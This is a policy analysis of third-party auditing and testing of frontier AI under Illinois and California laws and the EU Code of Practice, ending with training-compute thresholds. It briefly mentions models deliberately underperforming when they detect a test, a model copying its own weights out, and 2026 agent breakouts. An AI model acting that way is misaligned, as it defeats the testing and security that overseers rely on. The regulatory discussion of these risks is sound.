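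A year later, the auditor confirms that the company ran the test before release, recorded the score correctly and obtained the manager's approval. Because the company did everything it promised, the auditor reports substantial compliance. A copy of the model fine-tuned to stop refusing might have scored 85%, but nobody tested one because the framework didn't require it.

The act offers some protection against this. A framework has to cover how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, so a company that ignored thresholds would fail the audit. The auditor also checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements. If a company announced that its model was safe after its own researchers had warned that refusals were lowering the score, the auditor could report a violation. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which may protect a company that never checked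 whether refusals were affecting the score.

An auditor with the right expertise might also notice that the test was poor, but the act does not require the auditor to judge this, and the recommendations it requires are about compliance. The act also does not clearly entitle the auditor to test the model. It gives the auditor access to "materials" needed for the audit, and a developer could argue that paperwork is enough to show whether it followed its own procedures.

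Commentators describe the scope of the audit differently. The law firm Cooley expects that developers will have to substantiate their judgments about model safety and show that their safeguards work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) and the law firm Akerman describe a narrower check of whether companies follow their own standards and protocols. The legislative text supports the narrower reading. The audit would be as demanding as Cooley expects only if a company promised in its framework to demonstrate that its safeguards work.

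Illinois, like California, therefore requires developers only to disclose their approach to outside evaluation. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, which a company can do without promising much. If it promises evaluators a month with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the auditor will check that they got it. The audit makes it much harder for a company to break its commitments unnoticed, but does little to strengthen a weak framework.

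When a framework is vague, it is hard for an auditor to tell whether a developer has deviated from it. Illinois uses California's term "approaches" rather than New York's stricter wording. The audit clause that California removed would have required auditors to list unclear passages, and Illinois doesn't require this.

### Standards, liability and the supply of auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI sees the three nearly identical state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". AI safety experts interviewed for WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's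 Strongest AI Safety Bill* said the law would be the country's leading check on the power of major AI companies.

Trade associations objected most to the audits. TechNet's representative told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. NetChoice (2026) testified that neither companies nor auditors could interpret or measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight". The phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk" does not appear in the act's definitions or duties. "Meaningful human oversight" is an imprecise part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but an auditor checking whether a company ran the tests it promised will seldom need to decide what it means.

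TechNet's argument was stronger. The term "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where the standards cover things such as planning, evidence and independence. They can help an auditor establish whether a manager approved a release, but they contain no method for deciding whether a company "substantially complied" with a promise to test for dangerous capabilities. Two competent auditors could disagree about that, and the act has no process for settling the disagreement.

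People also disagreed about whether anyone could do the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, said that no company in the United States had accreditation to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). The Secure AI Project replied that audit methods exist and that a number of organisations already do this kind of work. Didech, the bill's House sponsor, cited small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. After the bill passed, CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* still described the question as unanswered.

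Kudon's point is weaker than it sounds, since no firm can be accredited until an accreditation exists. Few companies both train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year, so Illinois won't need many auditors. The harder task is to combine accountants' knowledge of how to test whether a company's controls work with AI researchers' knowledge of how a capability test can mislead. The act lets an audit firm hire the researchers on contract, so neither has to master the other's work. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a practice audit before 2028, which would also give auditors some experience.

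Cooley warns developers that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. That is partly the purpose of an audit, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer auditors who write cautiously. The auditors' own liability is less clear, because the act's civil penalties apply only to developers, for bad reports and for failing to follow their frameworks, but the act does not shield auditors from lawsuits. If an auditor carelessly approved a company that had ignored its framework, anyone seeking damages would have to rely on ordinary contract and negligence law.

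*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also consulting for it. The Illinois ban on financial interests would clearly stop an auditor from owning shares in OpenAI, but it might not stop the auditor from selling OpenAI consulting services, because the act does not define a financial interest. The auditor would at least have to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

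### Independent verification organisations

Other states have considered first approving the organisations that assess AI systems. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body of experts that a state recognises as competent to make these assessments. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted the idea in several legislatures.

In Virginia, the original bill would have required IVOs to obtain a licence from the state's technology agency (Virginia General Assembly, 2026). The final act, signed in April, created no IVOs, although Fathom (2026) celebrated it as "landmark" legislation. *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) only orders a study of whether such a scheme would work, due by 1 November 2026. The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist.

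Connecticut's legislature went further and passed a pilot programme in House Bill 5222. Fathom describes it as a voluntary framework in which IVOs assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. In Illinois, by contrast, the auditor mostly checks a company against the company's own framework.

California's bill, SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026, after large changes. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions. As written in 2025, the bill would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Legislators later dropped this presumption, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

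Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive" in a lawsuit over harm. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the senator, who is the bill's author, said it put into law the governor's expert panel's recommendation for third-party evaluation. The law creates a way to recognise competent evaluators, but no developer has to hire an IVO.

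SB 813 keeps the distinction between testing a model and auditing compliance, which Illinois blurs. It defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing a model's risks and choosing ways to measure them, and it defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The drafting is untidy, because an IVO must be an "AI auditor", defined as someone who conducts such audits, while another clause allows an IVO not to conduct them. The law also gives practitioners a formal role in setting the criteria for IVOs, by requiring the state to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

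California must write those criteria by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin. If the criteria are ready early, Illinois developers could use them to choose an auditor, although the Illinois act does not require it. Fathom reported on 18 September that Governor Newsom had signed an order to speed up the work, and two months later that he had published a roadmap for carrying out California's new AI laws.

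### Whether the duties deter small research groups

A companion law, which Newsom signed the same day, puts duties on auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), starting in 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without joining a state registry and paying an annual fee. Auditors must avoid any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have banned them from working for the company for 12 months before and after the audit.

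Registration, fees and the risk of a misconduct investigation could deter small, grant-funded research groups, which may know the most about testing models but have no compliance staff. The law also exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of the requirements, so it could favour auditing firms over groups with expertise in AI.

However, most of these groups evaluate models and do not audit compliance. Under SB 813's definition, a team that tests whether a model can help build a weapon is not conducting a covered AI audit. AB 1405 probably uses the term the same way, since an earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also passed. A small group could also work for a registered auditor, which would handle the paperwork.

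That answers most of the concern, but the boundary is less clear for safeguards. If a developer's framework promises that its safeguards will withstand expert attack, a group hired to attack them is evaluating the product and may also be checking a control that the company needs to comply with SB 53. The group might then have to register. Independence rules are harder to relax for small groups, because they often most need a developer's money or computing credits. SB 813 offers a workable compromise by letting an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings.

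## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, commits signatories to let independent experts test their most capable models, with two exceptions. At the time, American states were still debating whether outsiders should audit a company's paperwork or test its models. The code also describes how good tests work, in more technical detail than any of the American statutes.

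### What the AI Act requires and what signing changes

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the EU's sets no threshold for deaths or damage. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

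The Act states the developer's duties (evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security) in a few lines. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, take 40 pages to set out how a company can comply with them. (The code's other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.)

Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, although the safety chapter states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must still show compliance by other means. The code may eventually apply to them too, since the Commission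 can give it general validity across the EU, as The Decoder noted when the first draft appeared.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. The total of 21 is a little misleading, because the safety chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be between 5 and 15 such developers.

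The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not demand information, require access to a model or order a recall until a year later. By December 2026 it had held those powers for four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will interpret the code.

### Who wrote the code

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, chose independent experts to lead the drafting. One of its criteria was that they have no financial interest in the outcome. Three working groups produced the safety chapter: one on risk assessment, chaired by Matthias Samwald; one on technical safeguards, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; and one on governance, chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Each group had two vice-chairs. A fourth group handled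 transparency and copyright. Rishi Bommasani, one of its vice-chairs, was the first-named author of the report on which California based SB 53.

Nearly a thousand stakeholders from industry, universities and civil society were due to take part in the working group meetings, according to DLA Piper (2024). An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft drew 354 and a survey on the second drew 336. The drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text was due on 2 May and came ten weeks late.

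Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, who wrote the drafts. This left the process open to the complaint that the companies had privileged access, since they could argue their case in small meetings while most other participants had surveys and large meetings. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the four working groups, thought the results were favoring industry and warned that the third draft's requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

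Against this, the chairs had no stake in the companies, and everyone could answer the same surveys. The chairs also met member states and members of the European Parliament, and the European Commission promised further workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models in its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Some lobbyists thought the bias ran the other way. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticised working groups "led by members of civil society" and rules that were "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous".

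The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes notes in which the chairs explain most of their revisions and respond to several objections from providers. One useful objection concerned a requirement in the first draft that a company's report on a model match the documents it had used internally to decide on release. Respondents pointed out that lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it, and the chairs dropped the requirement. Other changes mainly benefited the companies. For example, when providers said that publishing their reports was too burdensome, the chairs let them remove sensitive commercial information and publish model cards instead.

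Providers did not get everything they wanted, since they failed to make outside testing optional or to keep manipulation off the main list of risks. But the final text has no explanatory notes, so outsiders can see what changed in the last round but not who asked for it. Publishing a record of the provider workshops would have answered the complaint about access better than the chairs' independence does.

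### From identifying a risk to reporting on it

A company about to release a model that is better at biology than its previous one must already have a Safety and Security Framework, the code's version of a frontier safety policy. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework sets out when the company tests its models, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards it would need at each level of danger.

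The company first identifies the risks its model could pose. It must consider four specified risks, one of which includes biological weapons, and search for others to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

It then analyses each risk, starting with evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as published research, past incidents and forecasts. It tests the model, traces the steps that could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a numerical range.

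The rules on testing preserve the distinction between what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, for example by fine-tuning it, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against the model deliberately doing badly because it has detected the test. They must test the safeguards separately by attacking them. In its report, the company then compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full abilities. The biology test in the Illinois example would be inadequate under these rules because the model refused to answer part of it.

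Samwald and colleagues also specify what testers need in order to do this properly, including a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering help to spot refusals that artificially lower a score. They say 20 business days is suitable for most tests. The second draft went further by suggesting numerical targets. For the gravest risks, the engineering hours a company spent drawing out a model's abilities were to average 75% of the hours it spent on its largest project outside safety. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced all such targets with stronger reporting. This was probably wise because, although the targets would have been easy to check, companies can reclassify hours and the right amount of work differs from model to model.

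If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. The company can choose the safeguards, and the code lists examples, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or limiting access to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around the model's refusals with prompts or remove them with further training.

The company also has to secure the model's weights against specified adversaries. At a minimum, these include a team of about ten experienced professionals who start with good tools but no inside access, and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. They also include insiders, including employees, spies and the model itself, which might copy its own weights out. The measures include encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every copy and running models in isolated environments. California's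 SB 53 also mentions internal and external parties, but only requires a company to describe its practices.

The second and third drafts tied the security requirement to Security Level 3 in a scale published by the research organisation RAND. The final text mentions the RAND report only as an example of relevant guidance, though the attacker it describes is still a well-funded criminal group rather than a government. A company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The company needs no such security for a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

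Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model in the EU. In the report, the company justifies its decision to release the model, gives the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples let an official see whether the model failed a task or refused it. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months.

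### Which risks are on the list

The first draft named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation and large-scale discrimination, along with the use of models to automate AI research. By the second draft, automated research had become part of the risk of losing human oversight, which left five risks. The final list has four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
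- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The main list of risks omitted discrimination after the second draft, and the final text mentions it only among the examples that companies consider when they look for further risks. The reason may be the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A fairly weak model can discriminate against job applicants on a large scale, and the second draft itself attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities" (what it tends to do) rather than its capabilities. The change is legally defensible, but companies no longer have to set danger levels for discrimination, even though it already happens.

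Manipulation stayed in the Code despite a similar challenge. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission on the providers' side in the same German register, asked the chairs to make it an optional consideration. It argued that manipulation depends on how a company builds a model into a product, so it is hard to measure in the model alone, and that another article of the Act already prohibits manipulative techniques. The first point has some merit, since a chatbot that remembers its users can exploit them in ways that a bare model can't. But testers can measure whether a model changes people's minds over a long conversation, and the final definition focuses on such abilities. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion in 2023, but none of the American state laws lists manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

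The code's entry on cyberattacks is also broader than California's, which probably leaves out attacks that people direct. The code covers a model that significantly lowers the barriers for human attackers, for instance by finding software flaws.

The code also distinguishes throughout between capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do), which the American laws hardly do. Two models may score the same on a test of their ability to break into computers, even though only one does so without being told to. A company following the code also has to examine that tendency. The model that breaks in only when told to needs safeguards against misuse by its users, while the other needs closer supervision.

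### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

The second draft required each company to describe tiers of danger for each risk, including at least one it considered unacceptable, and to explain how it had chosen them. Companies were to use a common scale where possible, and the AI Office might issue guidance on which tier was unacceptable. This would have fixed the main weakness of the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, which was that each signatory decided for itself what level of risk was unacceptable.

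The final text does not include the common scale. Companies set their own tiers, but under tighter rules than in the second draft. They must define each tier by what the model can do, whereas the second draft would also have let them use expected harm or harmful scenarios. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four listed risks, but companies may use other criteria for any other risk that tiers don't suit.

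The Code requires a company's framework to include a tier that the model has not yet reached, so that the framework doesn't run out of tiers just as the company's models become dangerous. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far, and describe in general terms the safeguards it would then need. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 had a similar requirement, an action for each threshold, but legislators had removed it by September.

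Each version of the Code set a firmer consequence for unacceptable risk. In the second draft, a company would describe in its framework the conditions under which it would stop. In the third, comparing the risk with the criteria would "inform" the decision whether to proceed. Under the final text, signatories will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If not, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw it as necessary. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and neither prohibition took effect. The European rule did, but it depends on the company's own finding, while the American bills would have let a court decide what was unreasonable.

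A careless company could still set its tiers high. The code limits this by requiring the company to justify its tiers to the AI Office, include a safety margin for tests that miss abilities and safeguards that fail, and consider all the risks together as well as individually. An official who finds the justification weak can challenge it using the full report. California has no equivalent document, because SB 53 requires only summaries of a developer's assessments.

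### When outsiders have to test a model

The first draft proposed external testing for models with systemic risk. Providers said there were too few competent assessors and feared that the requirement would turn into a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted stricter, compulsory testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) stated in the German lobbying register that it wanted the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

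The second draft was a compromise that required a company to use outside assessors for a particular risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself or couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. The company could disagree with the assessors as long as it said so in its report. The third draft required outside assessment "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe".

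*Key Considerations* asked the chairs to return to encouraging external testing rather than requiring it. It argued that Recital 114 of the Act lets a company choose between internal and external testing, so a code meant to explain the Act should not remove that choice. It also cited the shortage of experts and the lack of standards for judging them. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that industry bodies still called the external assessments burdensome.

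The legal argument is fair, but a company that prefers to test its own models can decline to sign and show its compliance some other way. The shortage of experts is a real obstacle, and the final text makes an exception for it. For each systemic risk, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company searched early and found no one qualified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

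The second exception could lead a company to search half-heartedly for outside testers, particularly as the company sets the security conditions they have to meet. But a company that finds nobody must explain this in its report and treat the lack of outside testing as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk was already close to unacceptable, that uncertainty should stop the release.

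The third draft called for outside assessments of systemic risk, "including model evaluations", whereas the final text requires only the evaluations. Outsiders therefore have to test the model, but they don't have to judge whether the company's conclusion follows from the results. The AI Office makes that judgment.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless it has shown that the model is similarly safe. It may not retaliate against them for their findings, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. These are most of the terms that evaluators need but American law does not require.

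The definition of independence may be hard to apply. An evaluator must not depend financially on the company, yet the company has to supply the computing that thorough tests require. The chapter does not explain when this support becomes financial dependence, so it is unclear whether a research group that could not operate without one developer's computing credits would count as independent.

### Models similar to ones already judged safe

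Repeating every test on a model that barely differs from the last one wastes effort. California's SB 1047 originally included a rule for such cases, but legislators removed it. The EU's drafters kept the idea and rewrote it in each version of the Code.

The Code's second draft defined a "similar model" as one that matched another so closely, from its training data to its safeguards, that most AI safety researchers would expect the same risks. Applying that test would have required polling the researchers, although a company in doubt could ask the AI Office. The other model could also belong to a competitor, whose training data the company would not have seen. The third draft introduced the term "safe originator models".

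The final text splits the question in two. A company first needs a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. There must be no other reason to think the model dangerous, and the company must know it well. The code presumes that a company knows its own models well, as well as any other model for which it has the weights and other necessary details.

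The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the company foresees no materially different way for harm to occur. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Third, nothing known about its design, abilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

In practice, this stops a company from claiming that its model is no worse than a rival's closed model. It is also far easier to check the benchmark condition than to find out what most researchers think.

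The rule has two weaknesses. First, models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the code's assessment. Second, small gains can accumulate. Suppose each new model scores one point above its predecessor, and the company reasonably treats each gain as immaterial. Since every new model still completes the full assessment, each can become the reference for the next. After ten releases the score is ten points higher, and outsiders may have evaluated none of the new models. The company's own tests or an official reading the reports in sequence could catch the change, but the code does not require a comparison with the first model in the series.

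### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code's second draft set no deadlines, and made the right speed depend on how serious the incident was, whether it was ongoing and whether the authorities could do anything about it. The final text sets deadlines for a first report, counted from the day a company learns that its model was involved.

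| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused an incident is enough to trigger a report. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then files a final report within 60 days.

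A company has twice as long to report a death as a security breach, and the factors in the second draft may explain why. After a breach, an intruder may still be copying files, and a quick warning lets others protect themselves. Establishing whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death can take longer, and doing so rarely stops an attack in progress.

Signatories to the code must report the theft of model weights, whereas the American state laws require a report only if the theft causes death or injury. The 2026 breakouts by AI agents are most likely reportable under the code too, provided the breach was serious.

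The chapter, however, gives precedence to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The definition does not list security breaches. A company whose model weights were stolen without further consequences might therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The AI Office could answer that theft is serious harm to property, and that the chapter's recitals call for reading it in light of its purpose.

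The final Code does not require an incident report for a near miss alone. The second draft encouraged companies to report near misses, and the third obliged companies to track and report them. *Key Considerations* objected to those obligations, arguing that the Act covers only confirmed incidents and that it was unclear what counts as a near miss. Under the final text, a near miss can still require a company to reassess its framework or update its report on a model, and a report on a later incident may include data on near misses.

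### How much of this companies already did

Critics called the code a wish list, while its defenders said it described good practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares each measure in the third draft's safety section with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including their safety frameworks and model cards. For most of the measures, it identifies relevant passages from at least five companies.

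This weakens the claim that the drafters invented the code's demands. Like SB 53, the code holds the leading companies to their existing practices more than it creates new ones. But Stelling and colleagues collected quotations and expressly did not judge compliance, so their method can't show how well companies follow those practices. A sentence about insider threats in a company's framework counts as precedent for a measure on insider threats, whether or not the company screens its staff. Even when five of the more than a dozen companies had written about a given point, many of the others may have written nothing on it.

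Other evidence indicates where companies had little established practice. The earlier check on the White House commitments found that most companies had published nothing about how they secured their model weights, which the code now covers in several pages of measures. In comments on the third draft, providers said that they struggled to test models in languages other than English because data and tools were lacking, and asked to limit such tests to languages they claim to support. The final chapter contains no rule on languages.

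Practice also varied between companies. Future of Life Institute (2025) later compared the final code's measures with individual developers' frameworks. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The code mostly adds detail to the first five companies' existing documents, while the other three, none of which has signed the code, would have to write a framework from scratch.

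### What the detail costs

The code requires signatories to assess, at least every 12 months, whether they followed their frameworks and whether their precautions are adequate for the models they expect to have over the coming year. They may do this assessment themselves. Illinois requires an outside auditor, but the auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework. Each jurisdiction therefore has only part of a good system. A company that operates in both will have an outside check on whether it kept its promises, but only an internal check, plus the AI Office's reading, on whether those promises were adequate.

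Much of the code's detail also depends on the term "state of the art", which the code leaves largely open. Tests, risk models and the framework itself must all meet at least this standard, which the glossary explains as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice. The standard rises as the science improves, which keeps the text from going out of date. But The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the code settles what makes a practice state of the art, who takes part in deciding, or how to resolve competing claims. Until someone settles these questions, a company and the AI Office can disagree about whether a test was good enough, and the code does not resolve the disagreement.

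The AI Office also needs enough staff to read the reports. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised its staff but said that constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. They also wanted the code to be updated regularly, perhaps every two years. Updates matter more for a detailed text than for a vague one. If a new kind of attack makes a listed safeguard useless, companies in both California and Europe can rewrite their frameworks at once, but the EU's list will remain wrong until someone amends it.

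The public sees less of this detail than the regulator does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. Under the second draft, they would have published both documents with limited redactions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so European researchers may learn more about some companies' precautions from that law than from the EU's.

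California is stronger on two other points. First, it treats extensive internal use of a model as a reason to review its risks. The second draft of the code did the same by requiring an assessment before any deployment, "internally or externally". The final text requires a full assessment only before a company releases a model on the market and when circumstances later change. It still calls for lighter tests throughout development, and its rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk covers internal use. But a company could use a powerful unreleased model for months before assessing it fully.

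The second draft of the Code had a separate commitment to protect employees who report dangers, and the third kept a shorter one against retaliation. The final text lists not retaliating as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". EU whistleblower law still applies to breaches of the AI Act, but the Code's chairs considered the existing protections insufficient and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

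The total burden on companies depends on how many must comply. The chairs wrote the chapter for a handful of frontier developers, and warned the Commission that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier.

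## Training compute as a legal threshold

All of these laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. Researchers had long used it as a rough guide to capability, because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. The American state laws apply above 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25.

### From a reason to retest to a test of coverage

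The first company policies used growth in "effective" compute as a signal to repeat their tests. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as raw operations. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, then finds a method that gets the same performance from half the computation. If it uses the new method for a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, raw compute doubles but effective compute quadruples.

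This measure suits a company comparing its own models. To find out how much a new method helps, researchers have to train models with the old and new methods and compare them, and the result can depend on which tasks they use. A regulator would need a common starting point for every company and access to those experiments, neither of which is needed to count raw operations.

The measure also serves a different purpose in law, where it can determine whether a developer has any duties at all. Under a voluntary commitment, a company that misjudged its effective compute would test a model later than it should have. A fixed legal threshold has to be updated to keep up with the technology, whereas a rule based on growth since the last test adjusts automatically.

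The American threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This figure was provisional, to be used until the Department of Commerce set technical conditions. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS notes that the general threshold is still the reference point for most state bills and was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. The state laws adopted the provisional 10^26 figure but omitted the threshold for biological models.

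Tests have not shown that models become dangerous at either threshold. The thresholds are easier to understand in relation to the models of 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold covered the best models of that year, while the American one was almost five times GPT-4's total. The first model known to pass the American threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

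### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and D the number of tokens of training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training requires about four more per parameter to calculate how each one should change.

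Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is nearly this size, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. To pass the American threshold of 10^26 operations with the same 400 billion parameters, a developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

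The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula must count only the parameters used.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same rate, 25,000 of these chips would need about 94 days to reach 10^26 operations. A cloud company renting out the chips could make this estimate without seeing the model.

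The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. This is usually good enough, since models' training compute differs by factors of ten or more, but a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have crossed the EU's threshold. California's SB 53 sets no estimation method or margin of error.

The Commission also had to decide which models count as general-purpose, since those carry lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), records that the draft guidelines proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations and the final version 10^23. The Commission explains that its earlier examples included research models built by universities and non-profits, which it did not want to regulate. The number is only an indication, so a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

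### A quantity mistaken for a speed

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations *per second* and measures a computer's speed. Policy papers often confuse the two. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the threshold in SB 1047 as 10^26 "floating-point operations per second (FLOP)", and CSIS expands the abbreviation the same way.

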